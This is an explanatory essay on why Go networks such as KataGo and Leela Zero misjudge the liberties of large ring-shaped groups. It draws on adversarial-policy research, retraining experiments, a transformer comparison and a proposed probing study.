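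Chain pooling, if the architecture included it, would also prevent counts from circulating around a ring. Wu (2017), in *Neural nets for Go*, considered taking a sum over a chain as well as a maximum. The sum would include each stone once, but it would still give eight for the L-shaped chain unless the network first corrected the stones' local counts.

### What is known about message passing in general

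Researchers have studied a more general version of this problem in graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges, and the stones of a chain form one. At each layer of a graph network, every node collects the values of its neighbours and combines them with its own:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}^{(k)}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u\in\mathcal N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

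Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, proved that a network of this form can distinguish two graphs only if the Weisfeiler-Lehman test can. The test labels each node based on its features, then repeatedly relabels it based on its current label and those of its neighbours, including repeats. The test distinguishes the two graphs if their collections of labels ever differ.

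A graph network can't always tell whether a group is in atari, however many layers it has, if it receives only the connections between stones and an initial label giving the number of liberties next to each stone. For example, it can't distinguish two separate rings of eight stones, each with one liberty, from a single ring of sixteen stones with two liberties on opposite sides. Both small rings are in atari and the large one is not, but a walk round any of them passes a liberty every eight stones, so the labels match. The running totals also match, at 10 or 11 on all three rings after 40 rounds. *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions* (2022) describes the general cause, which is that corresponding nodes of the two graphs have identical trees of neighbours.

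Xu and colleagues also ranked the sum as a more powerful way of aggregating than the maximum, because a sum can distinguish two identical neighbours from three, while a maximum treats repeated values as one. For liberties on a ring, however, ignoring repeats is an advantage if each liberty has a different number. Without those numbers, a maximum could show that a chain has at least one liberty, but not whether it has one or two.

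Adding such numbers is a standard remedy. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, lists attaching positional information to nodes among the less demanding ways around the limit, along with adding random features that make identical nodes distinguishable. It also recommends checking whether this limit is what holds a model back on a given task before switching to a more powerful one.

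The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Go networks. A graph network treats a node's neighbours as an unordered collection, but a convolution has different weights for north, south, east and west, so it can detect that a ring of eight stones has shorter sides than a ring of sixteen. Its input also includes the points inside and outside the ring. The scheme with the highest and lowest numbers needs absolute position, which the network can infer from the edges of the board.

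Each convolutional layer also has its own weights, whereas the calculation on the sixteen-stone ring assumed 40 identical rounds. Wu points out that the network has to learn each step of message passing separately. A trained network might pass totals in some layers and not in others, or cap them once a chain looks safe. The figure of 15 or 16 comes from one simple rule, and a real network could overcount by a different amount. Separate weights alone wouldn't make the theorem inapplicable, because the functions in Xu and colleagues' formula can already differ from layer to layer.

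KataGo's global pooling could provide another way to count liberties. Suppose the network marks a single chain, spreads the mark to all of its stones, and then, in a separate channel, puts a 1 at every empty point next to a marked stone. Each liberty gets a single 1, no matter how many stones it touches or whether the chain forms a ring. The mean of that channel over the board, multiplied by 361, is the exact number of liberties. This works for only one chain per channel, and the network would have to select the right chain.

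Evidence about what networks use pooling for is limited. Wu examined the 16 pooled channels of an early network and found detectors for the stage of the game, recent moves, ko fights, urgent areas and territory. None appeared to count the liberties of a particular chain. But that network was far smaller than KataGo's and learned to predict human moves, so a network trained by self-play may use pooling differently.

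## What do Go networks get wrong about liberties?

Leela Zero's users noticed its errors in judging liberties years before anyone trained a program to exploit such errors. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu pointed to issue 877 in Leela Zero's public list of reported problems, which concerns positions where the network fails to detect that a large group is in atari, or that a certain move would put the group in atari. The second mistake is harder to avoid because the network has to work out the liberties after a move that hasn't been played, not just those on the current board.

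Leela Zero's rules gave it little training in noticing when a chain runs out of liberties. They allow players to fill their own last liberty and lose the stones, as long as more than one stone is removed. Under rules that forbid such moves, the search never tries them, so the policy output has to learn which moves they are and regularly gets that training.

Search did not always correct the network's mistakes. In the forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, a user described a game in which Leela Zero estimated its chance of winning at as high as 90 per cent and did not account for the danger of filling one of its own liberties. Raising the search to 10,000 playouts, a measure close to visits, did not fix the error.

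### Giving the network the count

In the March 2019 forum thread *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ*, Wu explained Leela Zero's blind spots. He wrote that networks count the liberties of small groups without trouble but do badly on large, often "sea-urchin-like" groups. He was then developing KataGo, which has liberty counts among its inputs. He said that, as far as he could tell, these inputs entirely eliminate blind spots for shortages of liberties.

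Wu compared the trained networks informally. He listed no positions, reported no error rates, and didn't say whether the networks were otherwise alike. KataGo also uses global pooling and is trained to predict who owns each point, and either could help it with large groups.

When another user asked whether the liberty counts also improved play in ladders, Wu said they did not, or not significantly. The groups in a ladder are small, so networks already count their liberties well. The difficulty in ladders is learning that stones far away across empty space can matter. Wu's answer suggests that the counts themselves helped KataGo avoid shortages of liberties, because if it had only become a better network all round, it should have improved at ladders too.

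If Wu's impression was right, a network can use a correct liberty count well when it has one, and Leela Zero's network had trouble producing one. The comparison doesn't show what that network computes instead.

Wu's description of the difficult groups only partly fits his later hypothesis about running totals, because a chain shaped like a sea urchin has many arms but no loop. A network that kept running totals would miscount such a chain only if its arms shared liberties or were too long for the network's depth. A collection of heuristics would also explain errors on such rare shapes.

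Wu knew about the problem with rings before the attack on KataGo. In *Ars Technica article about go*, he wrote in December 2022 that he had tested Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, another open-source program, a couple of years earlier, and that both had a lot of trouble with rings. A known example was the two-headed dragon, a ring-shaped group that can live with eyes that would normally be false, meaning that the opponent could break them up. Wu added that big capturing races and ko fights can also be hard for programs, but that neither caused the problem with rings.

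### A program trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues set out to learn whether a program could find weaknesses in a superhuman opponent, not to test liberty counting. They learned about the problem with rings only after their program had exploited it.

Their program, the adversary, started from random weights and learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It trained only on positions where it was its own turn, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. In its tree search, it chose its own moves in the usual way, but at KataGo's turns it sampled a move from the policy output of KataGo's network. Its first opponents were early, weak KataGo networks without search. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it faced a stronger network or one with more search visits, up to 131,072 per move.

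An earlier adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which lost the game under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues therefore prevented KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside territory it could not lose. This is the "defended" version in the table.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
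| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Undefended | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Undefended | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last row covers only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 83 per cent.

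The adversary plays at a novice's level. It ranked around 17 kyu in more than 2,300 games on the public server KGS (kyu numbers fall as players improve). A Go expert on the team reviewed a sample of its games and found that every win in the sample against a defended KataGo came from a capture that KataGo had misjudged.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning can stay high long after the decisive mistake. In one game, it played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and its estimate was above 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary, playing White, built a square of four stones that looked dead, and KataGo surrounded them with a large group that connected to itself in a loop. White then gradually surrounded that group. Black could have saved it until move 189, with moves that even a human beginner might have found. But KataGo's estimate was still 91 per cent at move 248, according to *Adversarial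 policies in Go*. It fell below 1 per cent at move 250 and was back above 99 per cent at move 254. White captured the group at move 273.

This overconfidence is typical. KataGo's estimate is usually above 99 per cent for most of a game, and it often collapses only one move before the capture.

But the win rates do not measure how often KataGo misjudges rings. The expert also examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in all of them KataGo had formed a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four of these games, the adversary could have captured this group immediately or on its next turn, but it let the group escape. This was partly because the adversary's search modeled KataGo as playing without search, and so failed to predict that KataGo would defend. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adversary's network may sometimes misjudge rings too. In the other six games, KataGo broke out,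 but mostly with moves that it might have played anyway to finish a game it was winning.

### From sprawling groups to rings

The adversary did not use rings at first. At about every tenth of the training run, the expert looked at five of its games against each of four versions of KataGo. In the early games, the adversary won mainly against an old KataGo network playing without search. That network misjudged liberties in a variety of positions, and the expert found no consistent strategy behind the wins.

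After about 220 million training steps, the adversary regularly beat the strongest KataGo network when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to make a large group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with ko fights and single stones in atari. The group sometimes formed a ring, but more often it didn't. KataGo's final mistake was often to fill one of its last two liberties to keep two groups connected, which let the adversary capture everything.

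These games are evidence against Wu's impression that liberty inputs remove such blind spots entirely, because KataGo has those inputs. But the liberty planes in his 2019 paper cover only stones already on the board, so the network may have correctly represented the group's two liberties and still failed to compute that its own move would leave only one.

The surrounding ko fights and stones in atari make the error harder to interpret. Capturing one of those stones would often have saved the large group, so the group's literal liberty count was only part of what KataGo had to evaluate. These positions would also have been difficult for a network that tracked fighting liberties.

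After about 270 million training steps, the adversary relied mostly on rings. The earlier attack had almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Search easily finds a capture only a move or two away. To beat a program that searches, the adversary needs a group that is already lost several moves before its capture but that the network still evaluates as safe.

The adversary eventually learned to set such traps further ahead. Wang and colleagues examined 25 games that an older version of the adversary won against KataGo using little search, and 25 that the final version won against KataGo using ten million visits. In each game, they found the last point at which KataGo could have won and counted the moves from there to the capture. The average was 6.4 moves in the first set and 8.4 in the second, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

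More search helps KataGo. From each of ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, the expert selected the last position where it could still have won. KataGo found a correct move in two of these positions with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. But even with a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits.

The change from sprawling groups to rings therefore reflects both what works against search and what the network misjudges. KataGo's network may still misjudge large groups that have no loop, and the games at 220 million steps suggest that it sometimes does. I think those games are slight evidence that the network uses a collection of heuristics rather than a single procedure that fails only on rings, but the sample is small and most of the positions were tactically messy.

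The adversary formed rings, and won, only on boards of at least 12 by 12. This fits Wu's view that networks handle small rings correctly, but smaller boards may simply lack room for an inner group, a ring around it and enough stones to surround the ring.

### Opening and closing the ring

Minimal pairs of positions isolate the effect of a ring better than whole games, which involve too many judgements. Wang and colleagues composed one pair by hand, in which swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones opens or closes the ring. They made another from a real game between a team member and KataGo by changing the colour of a single stone.

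In both pairs, the large group is already lost, whether or not it forms a ring. The change doesn't affect the other stones' liberties, which groups live, or which moves are best. It alters the score by at most one point, too little to change who is winning. Yet many versions of KataGo's network, without search, evaluate the two boards in each pair very differently.

The cut in the previous section's sixteen-stone ring is the same kind of change. It creates what Go players call a crosscut, where two black stones and two white stones meet at a corner and each pair touches only diagonally, so the ring opens but the group inside still can't get out.

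Wu also illustrated three cases to show what happens when crosscuts break a ring. In case A, one group surrounds an enemy group and links back to itself. Cases B and C also contain surrounded groups, but the stones around them don't form a closed ring. KataGo consistently had trouble with positions like A but not with positions like B and C. This seemed to hold whether most of the surrounding group's liberties were on the outside or between it and the group it surrounded.

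The open and closed versions are almost identical in size, have the same liberties and trap the same enemy stones, so none of these features can explain why KataGo evaluates them so differently. A network that relied on an exact liberty count should evaluate the two boards similarly. These minimal pairs are the strongest evidence from KataGo's behaviour that the ring itself matters.

The evidence is still thin. Wang and colleagues describe the change in evaluation only in words, and so does Wu, who reports the effect across many positions but doesn't say how many. Wang and colleagues also made a pair of boards in which the ring is safe and a control pair in which it is open on both boards, but they used these mainly to compare activations inside the network. Recording the value output for each board in a larger set of pairs would show how often closing a ring changes the evaluation and how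 large the ring has to be.

The value output also can't show which quantity the network gets wrong. In his comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu recommended studying eyes before liberties, because he had seen the same misjudgement with both. Counting one eye twice makes a group look permanently safe, but overcounting liberties has a less predictable effect. A group with no eyes will die however many liberties it has if every enemy group around it has two eyes, so a network could overcount the group's liberties and still judge it correctly.

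### Other programs and human players

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo learned from their own games, so they need not share KataGo's mistakes. Without further training, the adversary beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent). Both programs had enough search to play at a superhuman level, so a novice would normally win none of these games. But the adversary's win rates were far below those it achieved against KataGo.

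Either these programs judge rings better, or they play differently and are harder to lure into a lost position. The adversary was at a disadvantage in the test because its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's moves. One of the researchers said that fixing this would have taken a lot of extra programming and might not have helped.

Wu's own tests suggest that other programs judge rings as badly as KataGo does. He looked at the policy and value outputs of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program of the same type, on particular test positions. All three badly misjudged the rings. These tests were informal too, but they measured the networks' judgement directly, unlike win rates. Wu thinks the programs' preferences affect how easy they are to attack. For instance, one that tries to win by as many points as possible will ignore more of its opponent's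 moves, which gives the attacker several moves in a row.

A human's games are further evidence that several programs share the weakness. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. *Human games* reports that he won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and beat both Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits. He also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on KGS at the time. He even beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

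Other people have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. In the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, one user reported that a 5-kyu amateur had used it successfully and that KataGo's creator was already training the program to resist it.

These players learned a general plan of offering the program a group to surround, then surrounding the ring that results. The plan did not require an exact sequence of moves or a precise arrangement of stones, so KataGo's failures are unlikely to depend on a few odd positions that the adversary happened to find. The agreement between programs is weaker evidence about the cause, because the four whose outputs Wu examined all use convolutional networks and all learned by self-play, and either could be responsible.

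## What else could explain the failures?

There are several alternatives to the running-totals hypothesis, and some of them could be true alongside it. A literal miscount can't explain all the failures, because KataGo's inputs correctly mark chains with one, two or three liberties, whatever their shape, and KataGo still loses rings that carry these marks. Wang and colleagues list liberty counts and rings as two separate weaknesses of Go programs, and mention the input planes only as a remedy for the first.

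### Why the correct count may not help

The input marks only chains with three liberties or fewer, so a ring that can no longer be saved may still have too many liberties to be marked. It also marks each chain separately and doesn't give the number of liberties that two loosely connected chains would have after joining. These gaps could explain why KataGo falls into the trap. They don't explain why its estimated chance of winning often stays above 99 per cent until one move before the capture, when the ring has only one or two liberties left and so is marked.

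KataGo can also neglect an input that matters. Tseng, McLean and colleagues found a clear case while testing defences against the ring attack (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One of KataGo's input planes marks moves that the rules forbid because they would repeat an earlier whole-board position. The researchers trained an adversary that gets KataGo to offer it two stones needlessly. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to take one stone back, but that move would repeat an earlier position. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This "gift attack", which involves no ring, won 91 per cent of games against KataGo's network of December 2023 at 512 visits.

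Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions didn't change when he switched between versions of the repetition rule. He estimates that the choice of version makes no difference in more than 99.9 per cent of positions, so training does little to make the network use it. Liberty counts matter in nearly every fight, so training strongly favours using them. That makes it less likely that KataGo has trouble with rings because it simply ignores liberty counts.

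### Eyes instead of liberties

A group with only two liberties is safe if each is a one-point eye. The network therefore has to combine the liberty count with information about eyes. If it wrongly treats a ring as having two eyes, marking the ring as having two liberties won't correct the mistake.

A mark for one liberty should, because a chain in atari can't have two eyes. On this account, KataGo's estimate should collapse when the ring falls into atari, which is roughly what happens. But KataGo was searching in those games, and search also finds a capture one move away, so the timing of the collapse is only weak evidence for this account.

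Wu has seen the same misjudgement with eyes as with liberties, and expects eyes to be easier to analyse, partly because a player only needs to count them up to two. Groups with two or more eyes also almost always live in the training games, so counting an eye twice should have much the same effect in every network.

The eye explanation has its own problem, which is that the original rings may usually have had no eye for the network to count twice. One of Tseng and colleagues' later adversaries got its opponent to form a ring that contained an eye, and they describe this as a contrast with the original attack. Wu's explanation could still cover rings without an eye, since he writes of a partial eye count going round the ring, and such a group may have places where an eye could still form. But this also makes the explanation harder to refute.

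Wu describes another mistake about eyes in an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players often judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is probably false, meaning that the opponent can eventually break it up. The rule fails for some groups that form a loop. In this position, the white stones around the outside are safe, and a and b are empty points:

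```
O O O O O O O O O O O
O O O O O O O X X O O
O O X X X X X X b X O
O O X O O O O O X X O
O O X O . O . O X O O
O X X O O O O O X O O
O X a X X X X X X O O
O O X X O O O O O O O
O O O O O O O O O O O
```

White has two of the four diagonal points at a and two at b, so both eyes are false under the rule. Black's stones form two chains, one along the left and top and the other along the bottom and right. Each chain touches both a and b. A white stone at a would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because both chains would still have b as a liberty. A white stone at b would fail for the same reason, so Black lives. Before the attack on KataGo, Wu already knew that this shape, the two-headed dragon, caused problems.

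A network that applied the diagonal rule here would judge a living group to be dead. KataGo loses to the ring attack because it makes the opposite mistake and judges a doomed group to be safe. The diagonal rule therefore can't explain that mistake, and counting an eye twice can't explain a mistake about the dragon. Exact liberty counts wouldn't show whether the dragon is alive either, because each chain has two liberties and the dragon's survival depends on whether White can fill one of them. If networks do make both kinds of mistake, that is evidence for several rules that each fail on rings, rather than one procedure that always counts too high. In the interview, Wu similarly says that certain heuristics work for ordinary groups and fail on loops.

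### Rings with gaps

The large group in an attack does not have to be a complete ring. In the game described in the previous section, Black could have saved its group until move 189. The ring was still missing one stone at that point, yet KataGo misjudged it.

Tseng and colleagues found a more elaborate case with an adversary that leaves many of its own stones in atari. It gets its opponent to build a long ring held together by bamboo joints, a common shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap:

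```
X . X
X . X
```

If White plays one of the two empty points in the joint, Black plays the other and connects the two sides, so in most games the joint is as good as a solid link. The adversary surrounds the ring and then plays into one of the joints. The network connects, as it normally should, and on the next move the adversary captures the whole ring. The network could have avoided this by capturing one of the adversary's many stones in atari.

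The stones don't form a closed chain until that last exchange, so a network that passed totals only between touching stones would not send them around this ring. The input planes also don't give the relevant liberty count, which is the count after the joint closes.

But Wu and Wang et al. both reported that KataGo's evaluation does change when a crosscut breaks the ring. The enemy stones in a crosscut separate the two ends, whereas an empty gap or a bamboo joint leaves them effectively connected. The network therefore seems to respond to whether the opponent can separate the stones, not to whether they touch or look round. This reading is tentative because the evidence comes from a handful of positions.

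Running totals could still be the right explanation if they cross secure gaps, but the same evidence would also fit a shortcut that involves no counting. In ordinary games, a connected wall that completely surrounds enemy stones has usually killed them, and a group that can capture stones inside it can usually make eyes there. A network might therefore learn that such walls are safe. This shortcut would fail when the enclosed stones have enough liberties to win the race, and it would no longer apply if a crosscut broke the wall.

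### Too few examples

Perhaps the network misjudges rings because its training games contained hardly any. Wu guesses from experience that large vulnerable rings arise in fewer than one game in a thousand. He adds that a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional play, and that Go commentators usually treat it as news.

KataGo's training run provided a test. From mid-December 2022, about 0.08 per cent of its self-play games began from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Wu chose these from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting versions by hand. Some gave the same group different numbers of liberties, and others varied how many of its apparently false eyes were real. Later, as Go players online found more kinds of ring, the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

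Within two months, Wu saw the network's policy and value outputs change dramatically for many of these positions, and they were still improving from one network to the next. He took this as support for his estimate, because a few tenths of a per cent could hardly have made such a difference if rings had already been that common.

The original adversary's win rate also fell sharply. It had won all 50 games against the last 60-block network before the change, with KataGo using 200 visits. Wang and colleagues tested it again against a 60-block network from May 2023. It won 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo played without search, and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 visits. KataGo networks of different sizes improved at about the same rate for a given amount of training data. If a shortage of layers had been the main obstacle, the deeper networks should have improved faster.

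The improvement did not extend to rings in general. After 1,155 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games against the same May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still attacked a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

Tseng and colleagues then repeated this exercise on later networks. In February 2024, KataGo's training began to include positions from the gift attack and from a newer ring attack. By May, the gift attack's win rate had dropped from 91 per cent to zero and the ring attack's from 65 per cent to 3. The researchers needed only 293 GPU-days to retrain an earlier adversary to beat the May network with a larger, oblong ring. The table shows how each improved network did against an adversary trained to beat it. The last row shows a network that the researchers trained themselves.

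| Network | Training on rings | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| Nine-round network | 9 rounds against adversaries | 59% | 42% (65,536 visits) |

The adversaries differed in how long they trained and where they started, so the rising figures for KataGo don't show that it got worse at rings. The oblong-ring adversary also beat older KataGo networks, so the weakness it exploited was probably there all along, and a year of training on other ring examples hadn't removed it.

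The rarity of rings in training explains why ordinary training never removed the error, but it doesn't explain what the error is. This explanation doesn't really compete with Wu's running-totals hypothesis, which also requires rings to be rare. These results count against the stronger claim that seeing some rings would be enough for the network to judge them correctly. If the network had learned a general method from its examples, moving or stretching the ring should not have brought the mistake back.

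### One kind of ring at a time

Tseng and colleagues also trained a network much more intensively than KataGo's developers had. They started with the 2022 network that lost to the original attack and ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the network with 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary to beat the improved network. The network soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the current adversary in every round, playing at 256 visits.

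The next adversary usually found another ring that worked. The rings differed mostly in what they enclosed, but also in size and position. The first round's adversary tended to use a small living group inside the ring, the second built a very large one, and the seventh and eighth used groups with ko fights. The ninth tended to use a small diamond of stones. It won 42 per cent of its games when the network used 65,536 visits, although it had trained with only about a quarter of the network's total compute.

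These differences hardly matter to a human player. Against the ninth adversary, the network could have captured the stones inside the ring before losing the ring. Someone who knows how to beat one of these attacks almost certainly knows how to beat the others.

The researchers also trained two new adversaries against the finished network, without letting them practise on its intermediate versions. The adversary with the bamboo joints won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits. The other, which passes on its first few moves and then builds a ring of its own, won 91 per cent. At 4,096 visits these figures fell to 4 and 5 per cent. The nine rounds had therefore helped, since the remaining attacks were harder to find and many failed against a moderate amount of search.

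All of this looks like patchwork learning, in which the network acquires a separate correction for each kind of ring in its training. A network that relied on a collection of heuristics would learn this way, but a network that kept running totals could too, if it learned to override them when it recognised a particular shape. The totals would still cause errors when the shape changed.

The training of the adversary with the bamboo joints favours the second possibility. It started from an early version of the original adversary that won mostly by attacking sprawling groups without a ring. After training against the nine-round network, it attacked rings. If the network's judgement consisted only of unrelated rules, its weakest points would not have to lie on rings each time. But the early version already attacked rings occasionally, and the gift attack shows that other kinds of weakness exist.

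In the forum discussion where Wu set out his hypothesis, another user had suggested that forgetting might be to blame. On this account, a convolutional network can't detect rings in general, so it learns to avoid them in one corner. When the adversary moves to another corner, the network learns to avoid rings there and forgets the first corner, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Tseng and colleagues' networks did not behave like this. With at least 16 visits, each network typically beat the latest adversary and all those from earlier rounds. The networks failed on new rings even though their training data still included games from every earlier round, which would have helped prevent forgetting.

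Wu thinks the shape an adversary settles on is largely a matter of chance. Ring fights differ in the size of the ring, whether it has an eye and how large, whether its links are loose or solid, whether the group inside is alive, how many liberties each group has, and whether ko is involved. An adversary that has found one winning combination gains little by searching for others. Ordinary fights have just as many combinations, but self-play explores those fairly well. Wu thinks too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings.

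This position differs somewhat from his hypothesis about running totals, because it attributes the failures to learning that doesn't generalise, without naming the faulty procedure. In the Go Magic interview he says that people are not entirely sure why neural networks make this mistake by default.

### Is convolution to blame?

Wu's original argument began with convolution, which passes information only between neighbouring points. In early 2023 he did not know whether a different design would do better, because nobody he knew had tried one in Go. Tseng and colleagues tried a vision transformer, which divides the board into about a hundred squares of 2 by 2 points. At every layer, each square can take in information from any other square, and training determines which ones it draws on.

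Their network had 16 layers and received the same inputs as KataGo, including the liberty planes. It learned entirely from games against itself, none of which started from prepared ring positions. The researchers estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of the best humans. It won two of three games against professionals with 65,536 visits.

The transformer lost to ring attacks too. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, far more than such a weak player should win. After additional training, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand with a ring attack.

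*Vision transformer*, the project's web page about this experiment, concludes that the results rule out convolution as the root cause. The paper is more careful: it says that convolutional networks are not the cause, but leaves open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

Even the paper's wording is stronger than the evidence supports. The experiment shows that a network without convolution can fail on rings. It does not show that convolution plays no part in KataGo's failure, since two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. It is also not evidence against the running-totals explanation, because a transformer could learn running totals too.

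It could even learn a faster version. Number the stones of a ring in order and let each stone *i* start with its own liberties, *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub>, as its total. Each stone also stores the position of another stone, at first the next one along. In every round, it adds that stone's total to its own and then copies the position stored there, which doubles the distance it reaches:

$$S_i^{(k+1)} = S_i^{(k)} + S_{i+2^k}^{(k)}, \qquad S_i^{(0)}=\ell_i$$

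After *k* rounds, each total covers 2<sup>*k*</sup> stones. On the earlier section's sixteen-stone ring with three liberties, four rounds cover the ring exactly once and give the correct total of 3. Each later round doubles the total, which reaches 48 after the eighth. If the ring is cut into a line of fifteen stones, the first stone's total settles at 3 because there is nothing to add beyond the end. A transformer layer can copy information from a distant square in one step, so it could in principle carry out one of these rounds. Nobody has looked for such a procedure in the trained transformer, and it may not use one.

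Sixteen layers may also be too few to judge a large group correctly. Tseng and colleagues reply that small boards should then have been easier for the transformer. But it remained highly vulnerable on 13 by 13 boards, and with 512 visits it misjudged a position they built by hand on an 11 by 11 board. These results make a shortage of layers a less likely explanation, but they don't show how the transformer uses its layers.

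Other comparisons suggest that the design matters a little. The researchers trained a ten-block convolutional network the same way as the transformer. Both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger, but the convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength. Tseng and colleagues also cite another group's hybrid of the two designs, which still made mistakes on a set of ring positions but did better than a convolutional network of similar size.

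The transformer and KataGo were both trained through self-play. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this causes the failures, because a program that only ever faces a copy of itself may have little reason to explore unusual strategies. This is close to the argument about scarcity, since rings in danger will stay rare in the training games if neither player tries to surround one. The transformer result therefore weakens the part of Wu's explanation about convolution, but not the part about rare examples.

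### Trouble beyond the search horizon

The writer Gwern had suspected that convolution was inherently vulnerable, and took the transformer result as evidence that he was wrong. He then suggested that some of the newer attacks work by delaying the disaster beyond the network's horizon. If the disaster is enough moves away, the network may not detect a problem in the current position. It then gives the dangerous line such a low probability that the search would need an enormous number of visits to reach the disaster.

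Gwern had two attacks in mind, and Wu disagreed about one of them, the gift attack. It works within two or three moves, so the problem is not far ahead. The policy and value outputs both have a blind spot there, but search corrects it more easily than it corrects errors about rings because the line is so short. Wu classed the other, the bamboo-joint attack, as one more attack on a ring.

The search horizon does help explain why ring attacks still work against so much search, since the strongest ones set up a capture several moves away. If the search stops before the capture, it depends on the value output for positions that still contain the misjudged ring.

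But distance alone can't produce the original misjudgement. In the previous section's minimal pairs, the capture is the same distance away on both boards, so a horizon would affect them equally, yet the network evaluates them very differently.

The adversaries don't win by searching more deeply than their opponents either. When Tseng and colleagues switched off the adversary's search and gave the nine-round network 512 visits, the gift attack and the two new attacks still won between 13 and 29 per cent of their games.

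### KataGo's current networks

Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of ring positions that it used to get wrong. He credits the examples that he and others added by hand, but still considers the problem fundamentally unsolved. He expects the network to fail at some point if the ring is large enough and there are enough complications. He gives no error rates, and a collection of positions that once caused mistakes can't show how often KataGo fails on new ones.

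The most recent KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test a larger and stronger type of network that KataGo released that month, because doing so would have required changes to their software.

KataGo has changed considerably since then. Its software had reached version 1.18.1 by late August 2026, according to the release list on KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*. A major release that year added support for transformers, which reportedly play much better than the older designs with the same amount of computation. There seems to be no published test of the 2025 or 2026 networks, with or without transformers, on ring positions. Such a test would also need to account for the training data, because if KataGo's transformers learn from games seeded with rings, a good result could come from those examples rather than the new design.

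## Can a probe show that a network represents a liberty count?

All the evidence so far comes from a network's moves and evaluations. To find out whether it computes a liberty count, a researcher has to look at its activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that learns to predict a chosen quantity from the activations while the network stays fixed. Nobody seems to have published a probe for liberty counts in a Go network, but the experiment would be fairly simple.

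### Fitting the probe

Leela Zero is the best network to start with because its input contains no liberty counts. The researcher runs many positions through the network and chooses a layer. At each board point, that layer produces one number per channel, so in a network with 256 channels every stone has a vector of 256 numbers. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* found that information about a point in Leela Zero stays at that point from layer to layer, so the stone's own vector is the natural input for the probe.

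Flood fill supplies the correct count *y*<sub>*s*</sub> for the chain that contains stone *s*. The probe's estimate is a weighted sum of the numbers in the stone's vector:

$$\hat y_s = w^{\top}h_s^{(l)} + b$$

Here *h* is the vector after layer *l*, *w* is a list of 256 weights and *b* is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\big(y_s-\hat y_s\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

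over *n* training stones. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit noise.

Taking one stone from each chain prevents large chains from dominating the data. All positions from one game should go into the same set, either training or test, because successive positions are nearly identical. The test chains should also have sizes and shapes that the training set lacks. For instance, the researcher could train the probe on chains of up to ten stones and test it on chains of eleven to thirty.

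A simple error measure is the average distance between the estimate and the true count. If three chains have 2, 5 and 9 liberties and the probe's estimates are 2.4, 4.5 and 7.3, the average error is about 0.87. Whether that is good depends on how well a probe could do by guessing. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) therefore compares each probe with a control probe trained on the same data with the answers shuffled:

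$$\text{error reduction}=1-\frac{\text{probe's error}}{\text{control probe's error}}$$

If the control probe's average error is 2.6, the real probe's is two-thirds lower. A score of 0 would mean the real probe did no better than the control.

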